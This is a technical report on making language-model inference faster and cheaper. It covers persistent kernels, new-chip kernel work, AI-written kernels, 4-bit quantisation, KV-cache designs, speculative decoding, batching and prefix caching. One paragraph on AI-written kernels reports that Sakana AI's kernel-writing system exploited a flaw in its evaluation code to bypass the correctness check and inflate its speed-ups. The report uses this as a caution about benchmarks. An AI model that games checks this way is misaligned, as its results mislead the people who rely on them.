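CUDA graphs, a feature of Nvidia's programming platform, remove part of the overhead of launching kernels. The serving program records a sequence of launches once, then replays it with a single command, so the host processor doesn't have to issue each launch separately. This is standard practice, and Nvidia's *Deployment Guide for GLM-5 on TensorRT LLM* includes CUDA graphs in its recommended B200 settings. The settings also turn on padding, which adds dummy entries to a batch to match a recorded size.

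However, the kernels in a graph are still separate programs, so between one kernel and the next the chip has to synchronise and loses the data in on-chip memory. Blackwell lets the next kernel prepare while the previous one finishes, but the next kernel's main work can't start until every part of the previous one is done. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that on Rubin, Nvidia's next chip design, parts of the next kernel can start as soon as the parts they depend on have finished.

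A persistent kernel avoids these boundaries by staying on the chip and processing one piece of work after another. Engineers often write a single operation, such as attention, this way. Putting a whole model into one persistent kernel is much harder because the program must coordinate every layer and all communication between chips.

### TileRT and the whole decode loop in one program

TileRT, a serving engine, does this for decode. Before the service starts, it compiles all of a model's decode work into one program. The host launches the program once, and it stays on the chips throughout decode. Inside each chip, some groups of threads move data while others do arithmetic or communicate with other chips. Results pass from one operation to the next through on-chip memory and cache, so the chips read and write HBM less often.

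TileRT can also give whole chips different jobs. For the attention layers of GLM-5.1, an updated version of GLM-5, one of eight chips selects which earlier tokens to use, and the other seven calculate the attention. A conventional program would usually make all eight repeat the selection.

Shan and colleagues tested TileRT on the InferenceX benchmark in August 2026, working with its developers. With 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, it gave one user 340 tokens per second on eight B200 chips. The best conventional result was 181, on newer GB300 chips with 4-bit weights. TileRT used 8-bit weights, so it had to read twice as much data per token.

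| Input and output tokens | TileRT, 8-bit | Best conventional, 4-bit | Best conventional, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 340 | 181 | 114 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 494 | 256 | 136 |

All speeds in the table are in tokens per second for one user. At equal precision, TileRT was 3.0 times as fast with the longer input and 3.6 times as fast with the shorter one. These ratios compare complete systems, so they do not measure the effect of the persistent kernel alone. The best conventional results with the longer input used multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding, but Shan and colleagues do not specify whether the 340-token run did. In a post that vLLM (2026) published, the TileRT team gives results for GLM-5.1 both without multi-token prediction and with it, at an average of 3.2 accepted tokens per pass.

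That uncertainty also affects the comparison with the memory limit. The ceiling of about 3,050 tokens per second for GLM-5 on eight B200s applies to 4-bit weights. With 8-bit weights, the chips read 42 GB for each token, so the ceiling falls to:

64 TB per second ÷ 42 GB per pass ≈ 1,520 passes per second

If each pass produced one token, TileRT reached about 22% of this theoretical limit on single-user speed. If it averaged 3.2 tokens per pass, it made about 106 passes per second, or 7% of the limit. The 7% figure is somewhat too low, because a pass that checks several tokens may need more experts and so have to read more weights.

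This speed greatly reduces total output. In August 2026, each TileRT decode server could handle only one request at a time, and throughput was 160 tokens per second per chip, counting input and output. The GB300 system that gave each of 12 users 154 tokens per second produced about 240 per chip. Slower services produce far more, even on the same type of chip as TileRT. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B200* reports 1,527 tokens per second per chip at 100 tokens per second per user, nearly ten times TileRT's throughput, although with 4-bit weights.

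The throughput figure probably covers 16 chips instead of eight. At 160 tokens per second per chip, a request with 9,000 tokens would take about 7 seconds on eight chips or 3.5 on 16. Decode at 340 tokens per second takes about 3 seconds, which leaves a plausible half-second for prefill with 16 chips. The vLLM serving program does the prefill for TileRT on separate chips and then sends it the KV cache.

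The public version of TileRT supports only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. By August, SemiAnalysis had dropped GLM-5.1 from its main benchmark as out of date. Engineers have to plan tile sizes, memory use and the division of work in advance for each model, and a new form of attention can invalidate much of that plan.

Some companies accept these costs for a premium service. In *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026), Xiaomi claims more than 1,000 tokens per second from a trillion-parameter model on a single server with eight GPUs. The system combines TileRT with 4-bit experts and a speculative method that averages 6.3 accepted tokens per pass in coding, so 1,000 tokens per second requires only about 160 passes per second. Xiaomi reports fewer accepted tokens in other uses, with an average of 4.3 for agents.

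### New chips need new kernels

A change of chip design can make years of kernel work obsolete. Kernels that use Hopper's special instructions for matrix multiplication do not run on Blackwell, because Nvidia replaced those instructions. Hopper's tensor cores put their results in registers, the small stores private to each thread, whereas Blackwell's put them in a new tensor memory and work on tiles twice as large. Engineers therefore had to change how the threads divide the work as well as replace the instructions.

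Developing a kernel takes time even for specialists. The FlashAttention-4 team published its first code about eight months before the article with its final results. It wrote the kernel in a Python-based language that compiles 20 to 30 times as fast as the usual C++ code, so each new attempt takes less time to test.

Chips with the same family name can also need different kernels. *MpFA* (2026) explains that attention kernels for Nvidia's consumer Blackwell cards cannot make full use of the data-centre chips, which have tensor memory and separate instructions for it. The B300, an updated data-centre Blackwell, can run the B200's kernels but calculates exponentials twice as fast. The exponentials for a tile therefore take half as long as the multiplications, so replacing the exponentials with polynomials is less useful than on the B200.

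The transition to Rubin is easier. Ibarra and colleagues report that the chip runs Blackwell kernels from the important libraries, so operators can start serving models on it quickly. But those kernels do not take full advantage of it. For example, a kernel designed for Blackwell's 228 kilobytes of shared memory per multiprocessor will not use the extra space on Rubin, which offers up to 328. Rubin also doubles the speed of 8-bit and 4-bit matrix multiplication, which again changes what limits each kernel. To get close to the chip's top speed, engineers will have to retune many kernels and rewrite some.

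Ibarra and colleagues expect Feynman, the design after Rubin, to bring another break like the one between Hopper and Blackwell. Nvidia has published the version number that its software will use for Feynman, and the number belongs to a new family, which is early evidence for such a break. How much kernel code needs rewriting will depend on instructions that programmers have not yet been able to test.

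### Kernels written by AI systems

If AI systems could write good kernels, operators would wait less for software after each new chip or model. The speed-ups claimed for AI-written kernels vary greatly, mostly because researchers compare the kernels with very different baselines.

*KernelBench*, which Ouyang, Guo and colleagues published in 2025, measures how well language models can speed up ordinary code written in PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models. In each of its 250 tasks, a language model is given a PyTorch program and must write a faster replacement. The tasks range from single operations to complete model designs. The benchmark checks the new program's output on random inputs and measures its speed. Its metric, fast_p, is the share of tasks in which the new program is correct and more than p times as fast as the PyTorch version. With p set to 1, the best models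 in the original paper succeeded on fewer than 20% of tasks.

A large speed-up over PyTorch may not improve on kernels that experts have already written. In the *FLAMIA* test, the expert-written FlashAttention-4 was 5.8 times as fast as PyTorch's standard attention function. An AI system that reproduced FlashAttention-4 could therefore report a 5.8-fold speed-up on that task, but an operator already using FlashAttention-4 would gain nothing.

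Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) used a harder comparison. In this system, language models propose changes to a program, and automatic tests select the best versions for further changes. It made a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Google's Gemini models run 23% faster on average than with expert-designed settings, which cut total training time by about 1%. It also sped up a FlashAttention kernel in a production model by about 32%. These are substantial gains for code already in use, but Google measured them itself. A faster kernel may also do little to shorten the running time of a whole system, as the 1% reduction in training time shows.

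Kernel tests can fail. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its "AI CUDA Engineer" had produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations. Outside users soon found that some of the fastest kernels did not do the required work. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code to bypass the correctness check. One kernel with a claimed speed-up of about 150 times was about three times slower than the original.

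By 2026, engineers were using AI tools to work on expert kernels, but it is hard to tell how much the tools contributed. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), a single-author preprint, reports 4-bit attention kernels with up to 2.13 times the forward throughput of the 16-bit version on GB200 chips. The author used AI tools to help develop the code, run experiments and analyse data, and checked the results. Much of the gain comes from the lower precision, and the preprint includes no comparison with the same work done without AI.

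*AVO* (2026) describes a more autonomous approach, in which AI agents search for better programs by repeatedly changing earlier ones. It discusses FlashAttention-4 as an example of code that is already highly optimised, and says that improving it further takes hardware expertise, a wide search and repeated debugging. In the profile from Stashuk and colleagues, the tensor cores were already busy 96% of the time on one task, so a new kernel that does the same multiplications at the same precision and clock speed could be at most about 4% faster on that task.

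Newer models, unusual chips and whole-model programs like TileRT have more room for improvement because experts have worked on them less. Shan and colleagues report that AI coding agents already speed up tuning within known designs, but that new kinds of transformation still need expert judgement. Whole-model programs are also harder for agents to improve, because the usual profiling tools time each kernel separately and give much less useful feedback when the whole model runs as one kernel.

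## Reducing the data and the steps needed per token

Even a chip running near-perfect kernels can deliver more tokens if each token requires less data or fewer passes through the model. Quantisation stores the model's numbers in fewer bits. Newer forms of attention shrink the KV cache or read less of it, and speculative decoding produces several tokens in one pass.

### Storing weights in 8 or 4 bits

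Developers usually train models with 16-bit weights. An 8-bit floating-point number (FP8) has 256 possible codes, while a 4-bit number has only 16. The common 4-bit type can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Most weights are far smaller than 1, so the software divides them into blocks and stores one scale for each block. The chip multiplies each 4-bit number by its block's scale to get an approximate weight. Many 8-bit formats also use shared scales.

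MXFP4, an open format that several companies promote, has blocks of 32 weights and an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 has blocks of 16 and an 8-bit scale that can also take values in between. The scale adds a fraction of a bit to each weight:

MXFP4: 4 + 8 ÷ 32 = 4.25 bits per weight

NVFP4: 4 + 8 ÷ 16 = 4.5 bits per weight

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.30 and two others are 0.11 and −0.06. With a scale of about 0.05, which NVFP4 allows, the stored numbers are 6, 2 and −1, and the chip recovers 0.30, 0.10 and −0.05. The nearest scales MXFP4 allows are 1/16 and 1/32. With 1/16, the largest weight becomes 4.8, which rounds to 4, so the chip recovers 0.25. With 1/32, it becomes 9.6, which exceeds the format's maximum of 6, so the chip stores 6 and recovers only 0.19.

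Storing weights in fewer bits raises the limit that memory sets on decode speed. Going from 16 bits to MXFP4 cuts the bytes per weight to 27%, so a step that consists mostly of reading weights can run up to 3.8 times as fast. The arithmetic limit also rises, because circuits that multiply narrower numbers are smaller and more of them fit on a chip. The arithmetic gain also depends on the bit width of the activations, the intermediate results that the chip multiplies by the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations. On Blackwell chips, this combination gets the memory savings of 4-bit weights but does arithmetic only at 8-bit speed.

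### Kimi K3 at 4.25 and 3.125 bits

Ibarra and colleagues calculate the size of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights in MXFP4. Their text gives 4.5 bits per weight, which is the figure for NVFP4, but their calculation uses 4.25. The correct figure is 4.25, because SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* page lists one scale per 32 weights.

2.8 trillion × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 1,488 GB

2.8 trillion × 3.125 ÷ 8 ≈ 1,094 GB

The second line is for a new format on Nvidia's Rubin chips. For each weight, the chip stores a 3-bit index into a table of eight 8-bit values. Each block of 512 weights shares one table, which adds 64 ÷ 512 = 0.125 bits per weight. The tensor cores look up the values during the matrix multiplication, which they do at 8-bit precision, so the weights don't need a separate decompression step. The format therefore uses less memory and bandwidth than 4-bit weights, but doesn't provide the speed of 4-bit arithmetic.

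Quantisation software can choose any eight values for a table and place them where a block's weights cluster, whereas the values of a 4-bit format have fixed spacing. However, 512 weights must share one table, while NVFP4 has a separate scale for every 16. Ibarra and colleagues therefore don't assume that the new format is as accurate as the 4-bit ones. Its accuracy will depend on how the software chooses the tables and whether developers train the model for the format.

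Both totals are too low for the real model. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a public conversion of the model to another file format, takes up about 1.56 TB because attention, the shared experts and some smaller parts stay at 16 bits. These parts would account for the difference from 1,488 GB if they make up about 2% of the weights. Eight B200 chips have at most about 1.5 TB of memory, so 1,488 GB might just fit but 1.56 TB does not. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that the weights in the 3.125-bit format need about four Rubin chip packages, which have 288 GB each. With the 16-bit parts included, the weights take up about 1,170 GB, slightly more than four packages hold, and the KV cache needs space as well.

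### Measured losses in accuracy

Large models can run in 4-bit formats with little loss of accuracy. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) tested two such formats on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of different sizes. In the best case, large models kept 98–99% of their 16-bit accuracy, which required a conversion method designed for these formats.

MXFP4 tends to lose more accuracy than NVFP4 when the conversion is simple. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) attributes the gap to MXFP4's larger blocks and power-of-two scales. Its software corrections bring MXFP4 to within 1% of NVFP4 on average and add about 6% overhead to matrix multiplication. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) compared complete conversion recipes on six models and found neither format consistently more accurate. In the same tests, Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit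 weights and 6-bit activations matched or exceeded the 16-bit model on three tasks, so wider activations were enough to recover the loss for that model at least.

Easy tests can hide the accuracy a model loses when it is quantised to fewer bits. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) report in *InferenceX v2* that DeepSeek R1 scored very slightly higher at 8 bits than at 4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They add that current models score close to the maximum on this test, and that developers often calibrate quantised models on popular tests like it, so users may see worse results in real work.

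Moonshot simulated 4-bit rounding while fine-tuning Kimi K3 so that the weights could adapt to it. It released the experts in 4-bit form, so they don't need to be converted after training. This approach probably reduces the quality lost to rounding, but outsiders can't measure that loss because they have no 16-bit version of the experts.

### Shrinking the KV cache

Operators can quantise the KV cache too, but the design of the attention layers has a larger effect. For attention that stores ordinary keys and values, the size at 16 bits is:

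cache bytes per token = 2 × sets of keys and values per layer × numbers per key × 2 bytes × layers

The first 2 counts the key and the value. With grouped-query attention, Mistral Large 2 stores 8 sets of keys and values for its 96 heads. With 128 numbers per key and 88 layers, this gives the 360 kilobytes per token mentioned earlier. If every head had its own set, the model would need 4.3 MB per token. Each head still has its own query, but heads in the same group share the same keys and values, so the model has less freedom to store different information for each head.

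Latent attention stores one short, compressed list of numbers per token in each layer, and all the heads share it. In Kimi K3, the list has 576 numbers and takes up 1,152 bytes. Separate keys and values for the model's 96 heads would take up 49,152 bytes, about 43 times as much. Any information about a token that doesn't fit in the list is lost to all the heads in that layer.

Sparse attention usually keeps an entry for every token but reads only some of those entries. In GLM-5.1, a small component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens and selects the most relevant. If it selects 2,048 tokens from a context of 142,000, the main attention step reads about 1.4% of the entries. This saves time but not storage, and the indexer needs some additional data per token. If the indexer skips an important token, the layer cannot use that token in the current step.

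Linear attention keeps a table that stays the same size however long the text becomes, instead of storing data for each token. In Kimi K3, each head of a linear layer has a table of 128 × 128 numbers. In the simplest version of linear attention, the chip multiplies every number in a token's key by every number in its value and adds the products to the table. To read the table, the chip multiplies it by the query.

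The drawback is that the model cannot look up one token separately from the rest. If the keys of two tokens point in directions 60 degrees apart, a query for one returns its value plus half the other's. Only 128 directions can be at right angles to each other in a table of this size, so a long text always causes some interference. SGLang's *Kimi K3* article describes two ways Moonshot's version limits this interference. Before adding a token, the chip reads what the table already returns for that key and writes only the difference, so a new value can replace an old one. The table's older contents also fade at rates that the model sets for each token.

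Kimi K3 uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers and latent attention, which can still look up individual tokens, in the other 24. Its cache therefore needs:

576 numbers × 2 bytes × 24 layers ≈ 27.6 kilobytes per token

The linear layers add a fixed 54 MB per request on each of eight chips. LMSYS reports that the model's smaller predecessor, Kimi K2.5, uses latent attention in all 61 layers. That comes to about 70 kilobytes of cache per token.

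The next table compares Kimi K3 with hypothetical versions that use only one kind of attention. The last column is for a context of 142,000 tokens, the median in AgentX.

| Attention in the 93 layers | Cache per token | Cache for 142,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for 96 heads | 4.6 MB | 649 GB |
| Grouped-query, 12 heads per group | 381 KB | 54 GB |
| Latent in all layers | 107 KB | 15 GB |
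| Kimi K3: latent in 24, linear in 69 | 27.6 KB | 3.9 GB, plus 0.4 GB of fixed tables |

These figures are for a single copy of the cache. When eight chips split the heads, each chip still needs the whole latent list. Each chip must therefore store the full amount shown in the latent rows, but the chips can divide the larger caches in the first two rows.

The available evidence does not suggest that Kimi K3 handles long texts badly. Moonshot's model card lists a score of 74.7 on Artificial Analysis' test of reasoning over long inputs, compared with 73.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But these models differ in many other ways, so we can't isolate the effect of the attention design from these scores. Moonshot also claims up to 6.3 times faster decoding at a million tokens of context.

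### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding works because a model can check several proposed tokens in a single pass, much as prefill processes many input tokens at once.

A method that needs little compute first drafts the next few tokens. It can be a smaller model, a set of extra prediction layers or a search for the same phrase earlier in the text. In multi-token prediction (MTP), the developer trains the extra layers together with the main model, so the operator doesn't have to run a separate draft model. Kimi K3 has no such layers, and operators need a separate draft model for it.

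The large model then processes all the draft tokens in one pass and calculates its own probabilities for each position. The server goes through the draft from left to right. If the large model gives a token at least as high a probability as the draft method did, the server accepts it. Otherwise it accepts the token with a probability of:

large model's probability ÷ draft method's probability

At the first rejection, the server discards the rest of the draft. It samples a replacement from the tokens that the draft method gave less probability than the large model did, in proportion to the shortfall. If it accepts the whole draft, it samples one more token from the large model's probabilities for the next position. A draft of *k* tokens therefore yields between 1 and *k* + 1 tokens.

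This rule leaves the large model's output distribution unchanged. Suppose the large model gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, while the draft method gives them 80% and 20%. The server accepts a drafted "cat" three times in four, so "cat" appears 80% × ¾ = 60% of the time. It accepts every drafted "dog", which gives 20%. In the remaining 20% of cases, it rejects "cat" and always replaces it with "dog", which brings "dog" to 40%. In general, the probability that the server drafts and accepts a given token is the smaller of the two probabilities for that token, and the replacement step adds whatever is needed to reach the large model's probability.

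In practice the text can still differ. In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw small variations in output even when the model always picked its most likely token. They saw similar variations when they changed the batch size without speculative decoding, and attribute both to rounding and the order in which parallel kernels add numbers. An operator can also accept more draft tokens than the exact rule allows, which raises speed but changes the model's output.

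### Tokens per pass and the effect of batch size

If the server accepts each draft token with the same probability *a*, independently of the others, the expected number of tokens per pass is:

(1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 3, this gives (1 − 0.41) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 2.95 tokens per pass. Each additional draft token adds less than the one before, because the server can use it only if it has accepted all the earlier ones. Seven draft tokens give 4.2 per pass, and no draft length can give more than 5. Real acceptance rates vary between positions, requests and types of text, so the formula gives only a rough average.

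Drafting also takes time. In tests by Liu and colleagues with three draft tokens, one pass of the draft model took about 12.5% as long as a pass of Llama 3 70B. For the much smaller Qwen3 8B, the figure was 37.5%. The server accepted 75% of draft tokens for the 70B model and 81% for the 8B model. If a check takes as long as an ordinary pass, the formula gives a speed-up of 2.73 ÷ 1.375 ≈ 2.0 for the larger model and 3.00 ÷ 2.125 ≈ 1.4 for the smaller one. A high acceptance rate therefore gives little speed-up if drafting is slow. A phrase search takes almost no time, and on code editing, where much of the output repeats the input, it beat the trained prediction layers on both 8B models tested.

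Speculative decoding helps less as the batch grows because it checks draft tokens with arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle, and larger batches leave fewer units idle. With three draft tokens, the model processes four positions per sequence instead of one. Decode therefore becomes compute-bound at a quarter of the usual batch size, or about 74 sequences instead of 295 for the dense model and hardware in Finn's example. At much larger batch sizes, the chips process four positions for every 2.95 tokens they produce on average, so total output is about a quarter lower than with plain decoding.

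The speed-up shrinks as batch size grows, but measurements differ on where it ends. Liu and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B with a trained prediction layer on mathematics problems, and the speed-up fell from 1.73 times with one sequence to 1.21 times with 128. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested a newer version of that method for a coding agent on Qwen3 8B. The method was more than 2.5 times as fast as plain decoding with one sequence, but slower than plain decoding once the maximum batch size exceeded 32. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) found that drafting by phrase search shortened running time but significantly reduced throughput.

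The speed-up from speculative decoding changes with demand because the batch size in a running service depends on how many requests arrive. Kong (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, estimates the batch size from the request rate and uses it to explain why the speed-up often shrinks on a busy server. A single-user benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to the speed-up at peak hours.

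With an MoE model, checking several tokens at once makes the chips read more weights when the batch is small. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 routed experts per token in each layer. If the experts for four tokens were picked at random, the chips would have to read about 62, nearly four times as many as for one token. Neighbouring tokens may share more experts than that, but the check still reads more weights than an ordinary pass. In a large batch the chips read most experts anyway, so the check adds little extra reading. Checking several tokens at once can therefore help an MoE model most at a moderate batch size, where the experts are already in use and the arithmetic units still have spare capacity.

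Some newer methods use extra chips to reduce the drafting delay. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) prepares the next drafts on separate GPUs while the large model checks the current one. It reports being almost five times as fast as plain decoding on average and about 30% faster than the best existing speculative methods, with the largest gains at small batches.

### From $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens

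Speculative decoding can reduce cost by a much larger factor than the number of tokens it yields per pass. Patel and colleagues ran DeepSeek R1 with 4-bit weights on GB300 chips, with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. At 150 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost about $2.35 without multi-token prediction (MTP) and about $0.11 with it, a reduction by a factor of about 21. A draft of three tokens can yield at most four tokens per pass, so most of the reduction must have another cause.

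The saving from MTP comes from both producing more tokens per pass and running larger batches. At 150 tokens per second per user, plain decoding has to finish each step in 6.7 milliseconds, which forces the operator to use very small batches. If MTP yields 2.95 tokens per pass, a step can take almost 20 milliseconds, so the chips can serve many more users in each step.

A rough calculation shows how inefficient the system is at that speed without MTP. Ibarra and colleagues put the ownership cost of a GB300 at $2.36 per hour. At that rate, $2.35 per million tokens without MTP works out to about 280 tokens per second per chip, and $0.11 with MTP works out to about 6,000. If these totals include input tokens, as InferenceX's usually do, the system needs about five chips per user without MTP, whereas each chip serves more than four users with it.

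The comparison overstates MTP's usual benefit because 150 tokens per second is close to the fastest speed plain decoding can reach on this system. The cost of plain decoding rises steeply near that limit, so any faster method looks extremely good. An operator who promised a slower service would use larger batches with or without MTP and save much less. Another DeepSeek R1 comparison in the same article shows the cost falling from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens, a factor of 4.4. The 21-fold figure is valid for an operator who must deliver 150 tokens per second, but it is not a general measure of how much MTP increases a chip's output.

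Both results come from SemiAnalysis' own benchmark, which uses random text. A draft method might do unusually well or badly on such text, so Patel and colleagues also tested real conversation prompts and found a very similar pattern of accepted tokens.

### Cheaper tokens of equal quality

Making tokens cheaper increases effective inference compute only if output quality stays the same. Speculative decoding with the exact acceptance rule meets this condition, so its whole gain counts. Quantisation changes the model slightly, so operators need to test the quantised version on their customers' actual work. Attention designs are harder to compare because developers choose them before training. For example, Kimi K3 needs less cache per token than Kimi K2.5, but it is a different model.

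Small losses in accuracy can matter a lot in long tasks. Suppose an agent needs 50 correct steps in a row, and quantisation lowers its success rate per step from 99.5% to 99%. The share of tasks it completes falls from 78% to 61%. If quantisation also halves the cost per token, the operator gets twice as many tokens per dollar but only about 1.6 times as many completed tasks.

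## Batching, scheduling and cached context when users share chips

Quantisation, smaller caches and speculative decoding reduce the work needed for each token. How much an operator saves also depends on how well the serving program combines requests that arrive at different times, vary in length and share limited memory.

### Continuous batching

The simplest serving program collects a fixed batch of requests and runs it until the longest reply is finished. A request that finishes early leaves its place in the batch empty. With continuous batching, the scheduler changes the batch after every step, removing finished requests and adding waiting ones.

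The timeline below shows a chip with room for two sequences. Requests A, B, C and D arrive together and need 2, 6, 3 and 1 output tokens. Each numbered column is one decode step, and a dash marks an empty place. The example leaves out prefill.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed batches, place 1 | A | A | – | – | – | – | C | C | C |
| Fixed batches, place 2 | B | B | B | B | B | B | D | – | – |
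| Continuous, place 1 | A | A | C | C | C | D | | | |
| Continuous, place 2 | B | B | B | B | B | B | | | |

Both methods produce 12 tokens, but fixed batches take nine steps and continuous batching takes six. Continuous batching also starts request C at step 3 instead of step 7. It is faster here because the requests differ in length. If every request needed three tokens, both methods would take six steps.

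Orca, a serving system from Seoul National University and FriendliAI, introduced continuous batching in 2022. On a 175-billion-parameter model, its developers reported 36.9 times the throughput of Nvidia's FasterTransformer at the same latency. The method is now standard, so an operator using current serving software already has this gain.

### Paged KV memory

A waiting request can join the batch only if there is room for its KV cache, and the reply's length isn't known in advance. Early programs reserved one continuous block of memory per request, large enough for the longest sequence they allowed, which wasted memory through fragmentation. If the limit was 8,000 tokens and a request used 1,000, seven-eighths of its block stayed empty. Gaps also formed between blocks, and many were too small for another request.

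The vLLM serving program solved most of this problem in 2023 with PagedAttention. PagedAttention manages the cache much as an operating system manages virtual memory (Wu and Deng, 2026, *Computational Challenges in Token Economics*). It divides the memory into small, equal-sized blocks and assigns them one at a time as a sequence grows. A table lists each sequence's blocks, so they can be anywhere in memory. With blocks of 16 tokens, a 1,000-token sequence uses 63 blocks and wastes only 8 tokens' worth of space.

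vLLM's developers found that earlier systems filled only about 20% to 38% of their cache memory with actual tokens. They reported two to four times the throughput of systems such as FasterTransformer and Orca at the same latency, because more sequences fit in each batch.

Newer models combine several kinds of attention, whose cache entries differ in size and in how long the program needs them. vLLM (2026) now stores all these entries in one shared pool with a single block size. Its first version for DeepSeek V4 still split the cache into 92 allocations and wasted memory on padding. Packing the allocations together saves roughly 10% of cache memory when the model's indexer uses 4-bit numbers.

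### Chunked prefill

A long prefill can interrupt other users' replies. A decode step usually takes milliseconds, but prefill for 100,000 new tokens can take seconds. If the scheduler runs that prefill in one go, users who were receiving tokens get no more until it finishes.

Chunked prefill divides the input into pieces and processes each piece together with a decode step. The prefill uses arithmetic units that decode would leave idle. Sarathi-Serve, a research system from 2024, used this method to serve 2.6 times as many requests as vLLM within the same latency limits, running a 7-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia A100. The gains of Orca, vLLM and Sarathi-Serve can't be multiplied together because their developers tested them with different models, chips and latency limits.

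Current engines combine all three methods, but long inputs can still cause queues. vLLM limits the number of tokens it processes in each step and by default takes requests in order of arrival. One long prefill can fill that limit for many steps and make the short requests behind it wait, which engineers call head-of-line blocking.

A simple remedy is to cap how many tokens one request can prefill per step. With a cap of 512, a 100,000-token prefill takes at least 196 steps, so the long request waits longer for its first token, but short requests can start in the meantime. In vLLM's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300 chips, capping prefill this way raised total throughput by up to 93% and multiplied 90th-percentile interactivity by about 2.3. These are the developers' own results on AgentX, where most requests need only a short prefill, so the gain would probably be smaller for a service that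 receives mostly long new documents.

Higher throughput can come with an unacceptable delay before the first token. Quilici and colleagues describe a change to SGLang that forces decode steps between prefills. On AgentX with DeepSeek V4 Pro, it raised output throughput by 141%, but the median time to first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) sets limits of 3 to 10 seconds, depending on the speed of the service, that 95% of requests must meet. Both medians are far above these limits, so the higher throughput on this workload is of little use for an interactive service.

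### Prefix caching

Prefix caching keeps a request's KV blocks after the reply ends. When the next request arrives, the serving program compares it with the stored blocks, starting at the beginning of the request, and reuses the blocks before the first difference. Later blocks can't be reused even if their text is the same, because their keys and values generally depend on all the text before them. An agent that changes a date near the top of its instructions can therefore make almost its entire cache unusable for that request.

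The hit rate is the share of input tokens that the program finds in the cache:

tokens to prefill = input tokens × (1 − hit rate)

The table applies this to a request with 142,000 input tokens, about the AgentX median.

| Hit rate | Tokens from cache | Tokens to prefill |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 142,000 |
| 95% | 134,900 | 7,100 |
| 99.2% | about 140,900 | about 1,100 |

Raising the cache hit rate from 95% to 99.2% cuts the tokens to prefill more than sixfold. Prefill time falls by less, because each new token still has to attend to the cached ones.

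Hit rates this high occur in real use. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* reports 99% for the 8,271 sessions from which the company selected its benchmark. *TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, reports 95.7% for an independent collection of 4,265 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Even so, cache misses made the providers prefill 3.8 times as many tokens as the new input alone required.

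Most of these misses followed a pause by the user. The hit rate was 97.5% when a request followed a tool result, but 84.4% when it followed a message from a person. The person might have spent several minutes reading and typing, and by then the provider had often deleted the cache. Some providers also seem to discard the cache entries they create during decode. Token counts for Claude and GPT-5.5 suggest that providers usually prefill the model's previous reply again on the next request.

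Prefix caching is harder for models with linear attention, because the program can't remove the latest tokens from a linear layer's table to get back to an earlier point. It has to save a copy of the table at each point where a later request might resume. vLLM saves one copy at the end of each turn's input, and another when a prefix appears a second time.

Sliding-window attention, in which a layer uses only the most recent tokens, has a similar problem because programs normally discard the older entries. Quilici and colleagues report an extreme case in ATOM, AMD's serving program. When running DeepSeek V4, ATOM found most of the matching prefixes but rejected them because the recent-token entries were missing. Keeping those entries at selected points raised the hit rate from 5.6% to 96.45% on the same trace.

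### What coding agents send

The AgentX medians of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens are for the whole published set. A version for models with a 256,000-token limit leaves out the longest requests and has medians of 88,768 and 376.

The distribution in actual benchmark runs is different, because each run starts partway through the recorded sessions and lasts only an hour. Across all the DeepSeek V4 runs on AgentX, Quilici and colleagues give these figures:

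| | Median | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 88,000 | 272,000 | 404,000 | 675,000 |
| Output tokens | 413 | 2,200 | 3,700 | 8,600 |

A request at the 99th percentile of length needs more than seven times as much cache memory as the median request, excluding any fixed-size parts of the cache.

Between requests, an agent usually runs a tool, such as a search or a test of its code. The median pause in AgentX is 3.84 seconds, and only about 10% of pauses last longer than a minute. At 50 tokens per second, a 444-token reply takes about 9 seconds. Ignoring prefill, a session with these typical values is idle roughly 30% of the time, but its cache still takes up space while it is idle.

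Agents can also start subagents, which work on part of a task with a separate context. Of the 393 AgentX sessions, 175 use them, with a median of four per session. A typical subagent runs for 2.27 minutes. Because several can start at once, the number of requests can jump. In AgentX results, "concurrent sessions" means the number of main agents, so a test with 50 sessions can have more than 50 requests in progress.

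AgentX includes only sessions with at least 20 requests, whereas half of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected contain a single request from the user. But the model calls in their data look much like those in AgentX. The median call has about 119,000 cached tokens, 875 new ones and 214 output tokens. Fewer than one call in ten adds 10,000 tokens or more, yet those calls account for over 70% of newly added tokens. A server therefore has to handle many short prefills and an occasional very long one.

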